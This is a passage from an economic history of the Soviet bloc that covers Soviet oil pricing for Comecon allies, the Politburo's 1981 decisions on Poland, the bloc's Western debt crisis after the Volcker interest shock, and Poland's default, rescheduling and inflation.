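(73.7 + 68.9 + 93.4 + 159.7 + 192.5) ÷ 5 = 117.6

For 1983 the calculation dropped the 1977 price and added the 1982 price:

(68.9 + 93.4 + 159.7 + 192.5 + 179.4) ÷ 5 = 138.8

The allies' price rose by 21.1 rubles even though the world price had just fallen by 13. The world price in the year entering the five-year average was 105.7 rubles higher than in the year leaving it, which raised the average by a fifth of that difference. Under this formula, the allies' price keeps rising until last year's world price is lower than the price six years ago. The formula gives 157 rubles for 1984. The CIA found an official Polish price of 159 rubles for that year, slightly above the world price.

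Grieveson and colleagues call the 1975 decision a particularly grave mistake that exposed the allies to the full force of the energy crisis and helped to set off the collapse. "Full force" is an exaggeration, because in 1980 the allies were still paying less than half the world price. However, the old rule would have given them oil at about 36 rubles a ton from 1976 to 1980 and about 93 from 1981 to 1985, which is less than they actually paid in every year up to 1984. After 1985 it would have hurt them by keeping the high prices of the early 1980s in place until 1990. It is also doubtful that the Soviet Union would have kept selling oil at 36 rubles while the world price passed 150.

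The allies were receiving a large subsidy while getting poorer from the trade. By 1980 their oil bill was four times what it had been in 1974, for only a third more oil. The Soviet Union eased the burden by letting them run trade deficits, which grew from 105 million rubles in 1974 to 3.2 billion in 1981, and by lending them the difference at about 3 percent interest. They still had to send more and more machinery east, which took some effort that could have gone into goods for Western buyers.

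### Less oil, on harder terms

The first cuts in oil deliveries were meant to help Poland. In November 1980, three months after the strikes that produced Solidarity, the Soviet leader Brezhnev wrote to Honecker asking him to accept 600,000 to 650,000 tons less oil the following year. The Soviet Union would sell the oil in the West and give Poland the money (Brezhnev 1980). According to a translator's note published by World History Commons, the Politburo decided on 28 November to cut deliveries to East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria to raise at least $465 million.

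A year later the Soviet Union needed the oil for itself. In the autumn of 1981 a party secretary, Konstantin Rusakov, toured the four countries to tell them that deliveries, which they had expected to stay at the 1980 level, would fall from 1982. The University of Maryland's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo, 29 October 1981* (1981) records his report on the trip. The Hungarian, Czechoslovak and Bulgarian leaders had told him that the cut would be hard but that they would cope. Honecker refused to accept it, saying it would seriously damage East Germany. He reminded Rusakov that his country supplied the Soviet Union with uranium and helped maintain the Soviet troops stationed there, and he demanded a written answer from Brezhnev.

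Brezhnev told the meeting that East Germany worried him most and he did not know what to decide. Arkhipov listed the Soviet Union's own shortages. The mines would fall 30 million tons short of their coal target, and the country needed to find 1.5 million tons of sugar and 800,000 tons of vegetable oil. Nikolai Baibakov, the head of Gosplan, warned that if Honecker got his way, the other allies would try the same. The Politburo asked three officials to look at the matter again, but the cut went ahead.

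In 1982 deliveries to these four countries fell by between 7 and 10 percent, and deliveries to Poland fell by 6 percent. The bloc received 71.8 million tons, down from 80.1 million, and deliveries stayed near that level until 1985. Meanwhile Soviet oil exports to the West rose from 54 to 66 million tons, according to NATO, which suggests that the Soviet Union wanted the hard currency. Its allies wanted it too, and the CIA observed in *Eastern Europe's Oil Trade* that the countries facing cuts, East Germany above all, had been selling more oil products to the West.

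The Soviet Union also set harder terms for future deliveries. In October 1983 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Tikhonov, told a Comecon meeting that the Soviet Union would no longer tolerate large trade deficits. Allies that wanted oil and raw materials would have to send better machinery, food and consumer goods, and help pay for new Soviet mines and wells. Soviet leaders repeated these conditions in June 1984 at Comecon's first economic summit in fifteen years. The allies could hardly meet them without making their debts harder to pay, since the better machinery and food were also what they could sell in the West.

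### The oil price fall of 1986

In 1986 the average price of oil on the open market fell from $27.50 to $13.60 a barrel, which badly damaged Soviet finances. A study from the time, cited by Grieveson and colleagues, found that energy earned the Soviet Union 80 percent of its foreign exchange. The falling dollar added to the damage because the Soviet Union earned mainly dollars but bought goods priced in marks and yen. It sold more oil to make up for the lower price but still had to cut imports. The volume of goods it bought from the main industrial economies fell by almost 17 percent that year.

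The allies got no immediate relief, because the formula would not include the 1986 price until 1987. For the rest of 1986 they paid about $30 a barrel at official exchange rates, roughly twice the world price, so in the oil trade, taken alone, they were now subsidising the Soviet Union.

The price that Eastern bloc countries paid for Soviet oil was due to fall from 1987. The CIA estimated that if oil stayed at $15 a barrel and trade went as planned, the Soviet Union would owe its allies 20 to 30 billion rubles by 1990. The agency doubted that either side would let the debt grow so large. A surplus in rubles would not have helped the allies repay their Western debts. They also could not simply sell their machines to the West instead, because the goods the Soviet Union was most likely to stop buying were the ones nobody else wanted.

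### Poland in 1981

The allies also relied on the Soviet army. After 1968, governments in East and West assumed that the Soviet Union would invade rather than let a communist government in the bloc fall, a policy known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. But minutes from 1981 show that Brezhnev's own Politburo decided not to apply it.

On 10 December 1981 the Polish leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, was preparing martial law but still hesitating. The Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981) records the Soviet leaders' discussion of the situation. They began with Poland's request for about $1.5 billion of extra supplies, from iron ore to tyres, in the first three months of 1982. Baibakov calculated that with the help already planned, the total would reach 4.4 billion rubles. Brezhnev asked whether the Soviet Union could afford it. Baibakov replied that it could only by drawing on state reserves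 or taking goods from Soviet consumers.

Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, then ruled out sending troops, even if Solidarity took control of Poland. He said the West had already agreed on sanctions, which would be a heavy burden. "We must be concerned above all with our own country," he said. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the Politburo's commission on Poland, thought an invasion would be a catastrophe and would ruin years of Soviet peace diplomacy. The foreign minister and the Moscow party chief also opposed it, and these minutes record no one speaking in favour.

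The cost clearly mattered, but the Politburo did not yet have to choose between invading Poland and losing it. Its members wanted Jaruzelski to crush Solidarity himself, and three days later he declared martial law. If he had failed, they might have changed their minds. Kramer (1999), in *Soviet Deliberations During the Polish Crisis, 1980-1981*, warns that the transcripts are incomplete and that new documents may overturn conclusions based on them. Because the decision was secret, people in Poland and the rest of the bloc still had every reason to fear a Soviet invasion, and the threat remained effective after the Politburo had privately abandoned it.

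### Gorbachev and the use of force

At the October 1981 meeting, Gorbachev talked mostly about meat deliveries. After becoming Soviet leader in 1985, he never formally cancelled the Brezhnev Doctrine, but Asmus and colleagues think it was dead from then on. They think he decided around the beginning of 1987 to leave the allies largely to themselves in domestic affairs.

Gorbachev gave economic reasons in his public statements at the time. In February 1987 he said that Soviet foreign policy was "more than ever determined by domestic policy" and that the country needed a lasting peace in order to concentrate on reform. That June his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Soviet diplomats that their job was to spare the country extra military spending. In February 1988 Gorbachev admitted that national income, excluding alcohol, had not grown in real terms in the twenty years before he took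 over. An invasion would have meant an expensive occupation, new Western sanctions and probably the end of arms control. Economic motives are hard to separate from policy towards the West, because better relations were largely a way to save money.

Gorbachev's speeches are weak evidence of his motives, since he wanted Western governments to believe him. The Soviet oil subsidy peaked in 1981 and had disappeared by 1986, and the CIA thought that falling oil income made the allies' machinery more important to Soviet plans. Both points make it doubtful that Gorbachev let the bloc go to save money on oil, as is popularly believed. The Soviet Union may still have been overpaying for the machinery. Oleg Bogomolov, who ran the main Soviet institute for research on Comecon, told American diplomats in June 1986 that the Soviet Union paid twice what the allies' goods were worth, although the CIA could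 not confirm this.

Economic pressure does not explain why Soviet policy in 1989 differed from that of 1981. Brezhnev's Politburo also faced shortages and sanctions, and it kept its troops out of Poland, but it pushed the Polish government hard to use its own. Gorbachev did not push his allies to use troops, and he did not force reform on them either. In October 1988, when hard-liners in Prague removed Lubomír Štrougal, the most reform-minded of Czechoslovakia's leaders, Gorbachev apparently did nothing to stop them. His restraint looks more like a principle, or at least a settled policy, than a way to save money.

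Most plausibly, economic weakness made it harder for any Soviet leader to use force, while Gorbachev's convictions kept him from asking others to use it for him. He may also have thought he was giving up little. Asmus and colleagues conclude that he neither planned nor foresaw the end of communism in the bloc. He expected reform to strengthen socialism there, and even after the other allies had begun to abandon the system, he apparently still believed that East Germany would survive.

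## How Western borrowing turned into a debt crisis

The six countries of the Eastern bloc together owed the West about $6 billion in 1971, when Soviet oil was cheap and hardly anyone doubted that Soviet troops would rescue an allied government. By the end of 1979 they owed almost $55 billion, according to NATO estimates, and Poland accounted for two-fifths of the increase. They had therefore taken on most of their debt before the Soviet Union began to cut its oil deliveries.

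### The plan to borrow and repay

The governments planned to borrow in the West to buy modern machinery, make goods that would sell there, and repay the loans from the proceeds. Some of the new factories would instead save hard currency by making goods that had been imported. According to Milanović's *How China escaped, and Eastern Europe was felled by, the Volcker shock*, Poland, Hungary, Romania and Yugoslavia each came to this policy independently. Poland's programme, under the party leader Edward Gierek, was the most clearly defined.

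The plan left little room for delay, because credits backed by Western governments ran for between five and eight and a half years on average. A country that borrowed $100 million at 6 percent to build a factory, and had to repay it in seven equal annual instalments, would owe about $20 million in the first year, $14 million in principal and $6 million in interest. If the factory took three years to build, the country would have to cover the early payments with other money, usually another loan. Even a factory worth building could leave the country short of dollars when the payments fell due.

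Governments could have invited Western companies to invest instead. Milanović thinks they preferred loans because a borrower controls the money. A government could use a loan to build in a poor region or buy consumer goods, whereas an investor would have insisted on a profit but also shared any losses. Tyson (1986) points out in *The debt crisis and adjustment responses in Eastern Europe* that borrowing at variable interest rates proved a bigger threat to national independence than the foreign investment that much of the developing world distrusted.

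After the oil price rise of 1973, oil-exporting countries deposited much of their new income in Western banks, which then needed borrowers. The banks offered the bloc cheaper credit than it could get by paying suppliers with promissory notes, which the suppliers then sold at a discount. Western governments helped by guaranteeing loans that paid for their own countries' exports. Even so, commercial lenders' share of the debt owed by the Soviet Union and its allies rose from about 60 percent in 1971 to almost 80 percent in 1979.

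The bloc's governments also looked like safe borrowers. State agencies made or approved every decision to borrow abroad, so bankers could suppose that the state would always find the dollars to repay them. Many lenders believed that the Soviet Union would pay if an ally could not. NATO mentions a version of this "umbrella theory" that covered Comecon's two joint banks. By 1979 these banks owed the West $5.2 billion, most of which they had probably lent on to members that could not borrow as cheaply themselves. NATO's country totals exclude this debt.

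American banks became less willing to lend after the mid-1970s, but West European banks kept increasing their loans. A lender could not easily find out how much a country owed to everyone else, because the bloc published no figures.

### Where the plan failed

The bloc did sell more to the West. NATO's ratios imply that Poland's exports to non-communist countries rose from about $1.8 billion in 1972 to $6.3 billion in 1979, or 20 percent a year, though rising world prices account for part of the increase. Poland's debt grew by 45 percent a year over the same period.

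Milanović argues that the return on the borrowed money was lower than the interest, and perhaps negative. He gives no calculation, but a good deal of evidence supports him. Many projects were unfinished, as Nuti observed, and much of what the finished factories made was too outdated or poor in quality for Western buyers.

A large part of the money never went into factories. In the early 1970s the bloc's governments set out to provide more meat, and several had to import feed grain to do it. Grieveson and colleagues quote a 1981 study by their institute that traced more than a third of Poland's debt to Western grain. The study also found that Poland ran short of meat despite producing much more of it, mainly because the government held prices steady while incomes rose quickly. Poles ate most of the pork produced with the imported feed, so loans for feed did less to generate exports than loans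 for machine tools might have.

Higher oil prices are a poor explanation for the debt of Poland, the largest borrower. Poland and Romania were net exporters of energy in the mid-1970s, and Tyson notes that Poland's terms of trade improved between 1974 and 1976, while those of the other bloc countries fell sharply. The bloc was also slow to correct its deficits. Between 1975 and 1978, the hard-currency deficits of Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary grew. Poland cut its hard-currency trade deficit by 30 percent, but Brazil cut its trade deficit by 42 percent, South Korea by 48 percent and Mexico by 76 percent.

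Recession in the West made things worse, though it is hard to say by how much. The share of the bloc's exports going to Western countries had been rising since 1960, so the bloc came to depend on these markets just as their growth slowed. Grieveson and colleagues used a regression for 1960 to 1990 to relate each country's hard-currency exports to its exchange rate and to French GDP, a proxy for Western demand. They found a large and statistically significant link with French GDP. But they measured exports in current dollars, and both exports and French GDP rose over most of the period, so the two would tend to move together even if French demand had little effect. In their trade figures, Czechoslovakia's and East Germany's total exports also grew faster in real terms in the late 1970s and early 1980s than before. Recession probably hurt the bloc's sales, but it doesn't explain why the debts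 were so large to begin with.

### The debt equation

A simple equation describes how a country's debt changes from one year to the next:

next year's debt = this year's debt × (1 + interest rate) − trade surplus

The trade surplus here is hard-currency exports minus hard-currency imports. A deficit is a negative surplus, so it adds to the debt. To find the surplus that holds the debt steady, set next year's debt equal to this year's. The debt then cancels from both sides, leaving:

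trade surplus = interest rate × debt

Dividing both sides by exports gives the share of its export earnings that a country has to keep back for interest:

surplus ÷ exports = interest rate × (debt ÷ exports)

A country with debts of $300 million and hard-currency exports of $100 million a year owes $18 million a year in interest at 6 percent, or 18 percent of its exports. It can spend the other $82 million on imports without adding to its debt. At 19 percent, it owes $57 million and has only $43 million left, so it must cut its imports by almost half just to keep the debt from growing, before repaying any of it.

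The equation also helps to explain why borrowing looked safe for so long. Lenders cared less about the size of the debt than about its size relative to exports. If exports grow at a rate g, that ratio stays constant when the debt grows at the same rate, which requires:

trade surplus = (interest rate − g) × debt

With interest at 6 percent and exports growing by 20 percent a year, as Poland's did, a country whose debt is three times its exports could run a deficit equal to 42 percent of its exports every year without raising its ratio of debt to exports. Poland's ratio nearly quadrupled in the 1970s, from 87 to 334 percent, because its deficits were larger than even these conditions allowed. The conditions then changed. If interest rises to 19 percent and exports stop growing, the same country needs a surplus equal to 57 percent of its exports to keep the ratio from rising.

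### The interest-rate shock

From 1979 the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, raised interest rates steeply to bring down American inflation. Economists often call this the Volcker shock, after the bank's chairman, Paul Volcker. The socialist countries could borrow at about 6 percent a year in the 1970s, but by 1981 they were paying 19 percent. Grieveson and colleagues take these figures from Schmidt (1985), in *Hard currency indebtedness of the developed socialist countries*.

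Most of the bloc's debt was short-term, so its members had to keep replacing old loans with new ones at whatever rate banks were charging. The fall of the dollar in the 1970s had already made the debt harder to repay, because the bloc owed much of it in West German marks and Swiss and French francs but earned mainly dollars from its exports. Each year it needed more dollars to pay the same number of marks.

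NATO's estimates show that interest was driving up the debt even before rates peaked. In 1979 Hungary paid its lenders $293 million more than it borrowed from them, yet its debt rose by almost $550 million because of about $840 million in interest. The same calculation for all six countries gives an interest bill of about $5.6 billion, or 12 percent of their debt a year earlier. Their combined debt grew by $7.8 billion in 1979, but only $2.3 billion of the increase paid for additional imports.

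The 19 percent figure probably describes new short-term loans at the peak rather than the average rate on all debt. About a quarter of Poland's debt consisted of official loans and guaranteed credits, and NATO assumed fixed rates of around 7 percent on these. If Poland paid 19 percent on the rest, its average rate was 16 percent. With debt at three times exports, interest would then have taken 48 percent of export earnings instead of 57 percent, still far more than 18 percent.

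High interest rates played a larger part in the debt crisis than Milanović allows. He remarks, half in jest, that Volcker ended socialism in Eastern Europe, but his serious point is that high rates only exposed investments that were already bad. A factory that returns 8 percent a year covers a loan at 6 percent but not one at 19 percent, and few investments anywhere earned 19 percent. Of the heavy borrowers that Tyson compared, including Brazil and Mexico, only South Korea escaped a debt crisis. It kept borrowing through the shock, but its export revenue grew by 42 percent between 1979 and 1982 while its imports grew by only 23 percent.

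### Comparing the debtors

The six countries entered the 1980s in very different debt positions. The table uses NATO's estimates and measures debt against exports to non-communist countries. The last column gives payments on old debt as a share of new loans. A figure above 100 percent means a country was paying its lenders more than it received.

| Country | Gross debt, 1971, $ billion | Debt to exports, 1972 | Debt to exports, 1979 | Payments on old debt as share of new loans, 1979 |
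|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1.1 | 87% | 334% | 85% |
| Hungary | 1.1 | 140% | 239% | 131% |
| East Germany | 1.4 | 95% | 223% | 94% |
| Bulgaria | 0.7 | 198% | 195% | 136% |
| Romania | 1.2 | 99% | 130% | 51% |
| Czechoslovakia | 0.5 | 46% | 112% | 65% |

Between 1973 and 1976, Poland used only about 35 cents of each borrowed dollar to service old debt. By 1979 it was using 85 cents, so heavy new borrowing brought in few new goods. Romania used only about half of its new loans this way, and its debt kept growing. *Eastern Europe*, a survey of the region's politics and economics, reproduces figures from an American firm, Wharton Econometric Forecasting Associates, for debt at the end of 1981. East Germany owed $12.8 billion, Romania $10.1 billion and Bulgaria only $2.2 billion. Wharton's figures may not cover the same obligations as NATO's, but they suggest that Bulgaria had paid down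 its debt in the intervening years.

Most of these debts look moderate relative to output by today's standards. Grieveson and colleagues put Hungary's foreign debt at about 40 percent of GDP in the late 1970s and 75 percent in the 1980s. Poland's debt passed 60 percent in the mid-1980s. In the other four countries, debt stayed at or below roughly 20 percent.

The debt was hard to service because only a small part of output earned hard currency. Hungary was the only country in the bloc whose hard-currency exports exceeded 20 percent of GDP. A hypothetical country with a debt of 21 percent of GDP and hard-currency exports of 7 percent would owe three times its annual hard-currency exports. Interest at 19 percent would come to only 4 percent of GDP, which a government that controlled the whole economy could surely spare, but it would take 57 percent of the country's hard-currency export earnings.

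A second country with a debt of 75 percent of GDP and exports of 25 percent would be just as short of dollars, because its debt is also three times its exports. But it would have to give up 14 percent of its output to pay the interest, which would be much harder on its people. Debt relative to exports is the better guide to whether a country can pay, but the burden on its people is easier to judge from debt relative to output.

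By 1982, according to Grieveson and colleagues' data, the payments due on Poland's debt were about twice its annual hard-currency exports. In East Germany and Hungary, they nearly equaled a year's exports. These debt-service ratios were about double NATO's figures for 1979, and more than double for Hungary. Higher interest rates explain some of the increase, but perhaps not all of it. NATO excluded repayments of short-term loans, reasoning that banks normally renewed them, and including them makes the ratio much higher.

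### Exchange rates and debt ratios

Any ratio of debt to output in the bloc depends on a doubtful exchange rate, because debt was in dollars and output was in forints or zlotys. Hungary, for example, owed about $4 billion at the end of 1976. At the 1975 exchange rate in Grieveson and colleagues' data, 8.6 forints to the dollar, a hypothetical GDP of 400 billion forints would be worth $46.5 billion, and the debt would be 9 percent of it. At their 1976 rate of 41.5 forints, the same GDP would be worth $9.6 billion, and the debt would be 42 percent of it.

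Grieveson and colleagues treat that change as a fivefold devaluation, and also count a threefold devaluation in Romania in 1981 and one of more than twentyfold in Poland in 1982, from 3.4 to 85 zlotys to the dollar. They argue that these devaluations were mistakes that raised prices at home without helping exports. But their figures are the factors that statisticians used to convert exports from dollars into national currency. Planned economies often recorded foreign trade in a special accounting unit with a dollar rate fixed by decree. When a government switched from such a unit to its ordinary currency, the recorded rate jumped, but exporters might receive the same amount of that currency per dollar as before. Some of these devaluations, particularly the Hungarian and Polish ones, may have been accounting changes of this kind.

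That possibility weakens another of their findings. In their regression, the exchange rate had no significant effect on hard-currency exports, which they take as evidence that devaluation could not work in a planned economy. They may be right, since devaluing the zloty does not improve the quality of the machines being sold. But if the biggest devaluations in the data happened only on paper, the regression would find no effect even if a real devaluation would have raised exports.

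### The credit stop of 1981–82

The surplus in the debt equation covers interest only. It assumes that when a loan falls due, a bank will replace it with another. If banks refuse to renew part of the debt, the country has to repay that part out of its exports as well:

trade surplus = (interest rate + share of debt not renewed) × debt

A country that owes three times its annual exports at 19 percent interest needs a trade surplus equal to 57 percent of exports to pay the interest, even if banks renew all of its loans. If they refuse to renew a third of the debt, the required surplus rises to 157 percent of exports, which the country could not reach even if it stopped importing altogether.

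Banks had begun to worry about Poland by 1977, when the promissory notes that Polish buyers gave to Western suppliers began to run for three years instead of the usual five. In 1981 Poland could not meet its payments and had to ask for a rescheduling, an agreement to postpone them. It needed another in each of the next four years. Romania had to reschedule in 1982 and 1983.

Poland's failure to pay undermined the belief that the Soviet Union would back its allies' debts. In 1981 and 1982 Western banks cut back their lending to the whole region, including countries that had paid on time. Hungary, for example, could service its debts as long as most of its lenders renewed their loans, but a bank that expected the others to pull out was better off pulling out first. Short-term loans made this easy, because a bank only had to wait a few months and decline to renew.

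Tyson reports that two-thirds of Hungary's new credit in 1982 and 1983 came from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Commercial banks supplied the rest, and she thinks they would not have lent without the Fund's implicit approval of Hungary's policies. East Germany belonged to neither institution and had to seek credit elsewhere.

### From deficit to surplus

Without new loans, the debtors had to spend less hard currency than they earned. The Comecon countries as a group went from a hard-currency current account deficit of $10.5 billion in 1981 to a surplus of more than $4 billion in 1983. This balance, which includes interest payments as well as trade, improved by almost $15 billion in two years. Austrian economists who studied the figures at the time found that most of the improvement came from deep cuts in imports, according to a summary of their work by Grieveson and colleagues.

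The cuts varied widely by country. Tyson calculates that between 1980 and 1983 the volume of Poland's hard-currency imports from outside the communist world fell about 52 percent, and Romania's about 43 percent. East Germany's fell about 5 percent by 1982 and then recovered strongly, while Hungary's were slightly higher in 1984 than in 1980. For most countries, trade within the bloc limited the fall in total imports. Total imports in 1983 were about a quarter below their 1980 level in Poland and Romania, but in the other four countries they ranged from 2 percent below that level to 19 percent above it.

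Poland and Romania therefore made most of the cuts in imports. Hungary relied more on exports, raising the volume of its sales to non-socialist markets by 21 percent between 1980 and 1983. Because the dollar was rising, the dollar value of those sales grew by only 4 percent. The Soviet Union, which was selling more oil to the West in these years, must also have contributed to the group's surplus.

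Cutting Western imports did more damage than an equal cut in other spending would have. A Polish factory with West German machines needed West German parts, and Soviet ones would not fit. Tyson notes that imports from the West complemented those from the bloc, so a country could not cut them much in the short run without losing output. New machinery was easier to give up than parts or grain, so the import cuts deepened the slump in investment. That slump had begun before the loss of credit. Investment had been falling as a share of income since 1976, when governments voluntarily started trying to reduce their deficits. Once they lost credit, they could no longer do so gradually.

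Mexico's imports fell even further than Poland's, by 63 percent in real terms between 1981 and 1983. But in Latin America private employers decided whom to lay off, and some workers lost their jobs while others kept their wages. State firms in the Eastern bloc rarely dismissed anyone, so austerity lowered real income in almost every household.

The debt fell for a time, partly because of the surpluses and partly because the dollar strengthened. A typical bloc country owed 40 to 50 percent of its hard-currency debt in currencies other than the dollar, so when the dollar rose between 1982 and 1984, that portion shrank in dollar terms. Tyson found that this sometimes reduced the measured debt by more than the surpluses did.

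In 1985 Schmidt warned that the socialist debtors had mostly postponed their adjustment rather than completed it. The trade figures for that year support him. According to *Zunehmende Schwierigkeiten im Ost-West-Handel* (1986), an Austrian survey of East–West trade, the East's imports from the West rose and its exports fell, reducing its trade surplus to between $2 billion and $3 billion. These figures appear to include the Soviet Union. Interest cost more than $6 billion, so by the debt equation the debt should have grown by at least $3 billion. It grew by about $6.5 billion, to $90 billion, partly because the dollar had started to fall and debts in marks and francs were again becoming worth more in dollars.

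## Poland's default and failed price reforms

Poland borrowed more than any other country in the Eastern bloc and was the first to stop paying. Komornicka's *Epilogue and Conclusion* (2024) reports that its debt grew 24-fold between 1970 and 1980. She finds that only about a quarter of the debt paid for consumption and that the rest went into industry, where factories making cars, buses and audio equipment came to depend entirely on Western supplies. The Vienna study that traced more than a third of the debt to Western grain seems to contradict this, but the two may classify feed grain differently, since it can count as either an input to farming or food consumption.

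Both sides had some idea of the risk. Polish leaders admitted the danger in the early 1970s, when they debated which Western production licences to buy. According to *Role of a creditor in the making of a debt crisis*, France's finance ministry warned that Poland would become unable to repay, but the government lent more anyway to ease tensions with the East. Western governments lent or guaranteed about half of what Poland borrowed in the 1970s, so politics was bound to affect what happened when Poland ran out of money.

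### Why food prices were dangerous

Shortly before Christmas 1970, the Polish government raised food prices, and workers in the Baltic ports went on strike. Soldiers and police killed dozens of people. The unrest led the party to replace its leader, Władysław Gomułka, with Edward Gierek, who soon cancelled the increases and then held food prices down while wages rose quickly.

In June 1976 Edward Gierek's government announced steep increases in food prices. Workers struck at the Ursus tractor factory near Warsaw and rioted in Radom, and the government withdrew the increases within about a day. In July 1980 it raised meat prices less conspicuously, by moving better cuts into shops that charged more. Strikes spread for weeks and reached the Gdańsk shipyard in August, and Solidarity grew out of them.

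Delay made each price increase harder. Nuti calls the difference between what people want to spend and the value of the goods on sale at official prices the "inflationary gap". The money they cannot spend accumulates as an "inflationary overhang". Suppose households want to spend 1,000 billion zlotys a year and the shops have goods worth 950 billion. In the first year, a price rise of about 5 percent would close the gap. If the government waits four years, households will have saved 200 billion zlotys. If they try to spend all of it in the fifth year, they will have 1,200 billion to spend on the same 950 billion worth of goods, and prices will have to rise 26 percent to close the gap.

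Poles also knew that the government was responsible for price increases, because it set the prices itself, whereas a West German shopper might blame the butcher or the weather for expensive meat. The Polish government also employed most of the people who had to pay those prices. Without free elections or, before Solidarity, independent unions, their most effective way to object was to strike. The government's withdrawal of price increases after strikes in 1976 showed that this could work, but it left the subsidies in place, so prices would still have to rise later.

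### The failure to pay in 1981

By the late 1970s experts thought that only substantial Western help could repair Poland's finances, but Gierek's government ruled out each way of getting it. The Soviet Union blocked membership of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Asking creditors to reschedule the debt would have meant admitting that the borrowing strategy had failed, and an open default would have cut off new loans and perhaps caused unrest at home. The strikes of 1980 brought Gierek down, and his successors, Stanisław Kania and then Wojciech Jaruzelski, agreed to seek both IMF membership and a rescheduling.

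In March 1981 Polish bankers told their creditors that the country could not pay its instalments, but nobody formally declared a default. Nuti explains in *Poland economic collapse and socialist renewal* that Western bankers did not want to call in their loans and acknowledge their losses as long as Poland paid the interest. Komornicka adds that creditors feared other debtors in Eastern Europe and Latin America would follow Poland into bankruptcy.

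Poland had to negotiate with both the Paris Club, which represented creditor governments, and the London Club, which represented banks. The governments settled first. On 27 April 1981, fifteen of them agreed to reschedule $2.2 billion, according to the Paris Club's *Debt treatment*. Euromoney's *The secrets of the Polish Memorandum* reports that Poland could postpone 90 percent of the interest and principal payments covered by the agreement. The governments also added a "tank clause", which made the deal valid only if there was no military intervention in Poland.

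The banks took longer, partly because there were so many of them. In April 1981 a 19-member task force was negotiating for some 350 banks, according to The Press' *Poland to delay debt payment* (1981). By the following February Multinational Monitor (1982) counted 501 banks, which refused to reveal even to one another how much they had at stake. Their terms were also stricter than those of the governments, which had let Poland postpone most of its interest. In November the banks gave Poland seven more years to repay $2.4 billion of principal, but only if it paid another $500 million in interest by the end of the year, according to Time's *Bankers pressure Poland to pay interest on its staggering debts*.

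### Martial law as an economic turning point

Jaruzelski declared martial law on 13 December 1981, less than three weeks before the banks' deadline. With Solidarity's leaders in detention and soldiers on the streets, the government could impose the kind of price increases that strikers had prevented in 1970, 1976 and 1980. Consumer prices doubled in 1982. Real wages fell by 25 percent, according to Skobelski's (2023) study based on party archives, *Goodbye PRL. Referendum z 29 listopada 1987 roku*.

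Deep import cuts produced a trade surplus. The Institute of International Finance's *Poland* (1988), a confidential report for the institute's member banks, records a hard-currency trade deficit of $0.8 billion in 1981, followed by surpluses of $0.3 billion in 1982 and $1.4 billion in 1984. Exports fell in 1982, so that year's improvement came entirely from lower imports.

Martial law also split the creditors. Western governments stopped lending and cut off all but essential deliveries, and Poland stopped paying the instalments it owed them. According to Komornicka, the banks took military rule as proof that Poland was creditworthy. They signed their agreement in April 1982. The Soviet Union provided new loans and raw materials. At the end of 1982 Poland owed $1.6 billion in overdue interest, all of it to governments.

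Western sanctions deprived Polish factories of parts and credit, but the breakdown in relations also spared the country several years of payments to its largest group of creditors. Poland still owed the money, and interest kept accumulating on it.

### How unpaid interest enlarged the debt

The table shows the course of the crisis. Figures for 1981 to 1987 come from the Institute of International Finance, and those for 1987 are estimates. The debt and output figures for 1989 come from the Library of Congress' *After the Fall of Communism*, and the rest are rounded official Polish statistics. Output is GDP, except in 1980 and 1989, when it is net material product.

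| Year | Debt at year-end, $ billion | Overdue interest, $ billion | Change in output | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | about 24 | – | −6% | 9% |
| 1981 | 26.0 | 0.6 | −10.0% | 19% |
| 1982 | 26.5 | 1.6 | −4.8% | 104% |
| 1983 | 26.4 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 26% |
| 1984 | 26.9 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 15% |
| 1985 | 29.6 | 4.4 | 3.6% | 15% |
| 1986 | 33.5 | 3.3 | 5.1% | 15% |
| 1987 | 39.4 | 0 | 3.5% | 27% |
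| 1988 | about 39 | – | 4% | 60% |
| 1989 | 40.8 | – | −0.2% | 251% |

Nuti estimates that Poland's national income fell by 15 percent in 1981 and Skobelski estimates 22 percent, while the bankers estimate that GDP fell by 10 percent.

Poland ran a trade surplus every year from 1982 to 1987, but its debt still grew. The surpluses totaled $5.6 billion, while $16.9 billion of interest fell due. Private transfers from abroad helped, and by 1987 they brought in more hard currency than the trade surplus did. The current account deficits over those six years still totaled $6.5 billion, about half of the increase in the debt. Most of the other half came from the falling dollar. In 1987 the debt rose by $5.9 billion, although net borrowing was only about $1.3 billion.

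Between 1985 and 1987 Poland paid $3.3 billion of the $8.2 billion in interest that fell due. The rest went overdue or was rescheduled as new debt, and then bore interest itself. The table shows no overdue interest for 1987 because the Paris Club folded the unpaid interest into a new agreement that December.

Talks with creditor governments resumed after martial law ended in July 1983. The Paris Club's *Poland* lists two agreements in 1985 and others in December 1987 and February 1990. Including those with banks, Poland signed eleven agreements between 1981 and 1990, and *Restrukturyzacja zadłużenia Polski do roku 1990* concludes that they only postponed repayment. The 1987 agreement with governments spread $8.8 billion over ten years, with nothing due on it for the first five. In July 1987, about 550 banks had provisionally agreed to spread $8.2 billion over fifteen years, with repayments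 rising from 1 percent of the total in 1989 to 14 percent in 2002.

Poland joined the IMF on 12 June 1986, and the United States lifted the last of its economic sanctions in February 1987. Membership brought no immediate money. The IMF wanted Poland to balance its hard-currency current account much sooner than the government thought it could, because this required holding down consumption. The World Bank had $250 million of project loans ready but was waiting for the IMF's decision, and the banks would reschedule payments due from 1991 to 1993 only if Poland had an IMF programme. The government could get new credit only by imposing austerity, which required some public consent without martial law.

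### Two measures of inflation

Published figures for Polish inflation in 1989 range from about 250 to 640 percent. Both are official, but the lower figure compares average prices in 1989 with those in 1988, while the higher compares prices in December of each year. They differ because most of the increase came late in 1989.

Year-end and average inflation can differ widely. If prices stay at 100 throughout one year and then rise by 10 percent every month of the next, they end at 314, so year-end inflation is 214 percent. The average price over the second year is only 196, because prices were still low in the early months, so average inflation is 96 percent. If prices then stop rising, the following year will show average inflation of 60 percent and year-end inflation of zero.

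The Library of Congress gives a third figure for 1989 inflation, 343.8 percent. This appears to be an index number, with the 1988 average set at 100, misreported as a rate of increase. If so, prices rose by 243.8 percent, which is close to the official average.

### The referendum of November 1987

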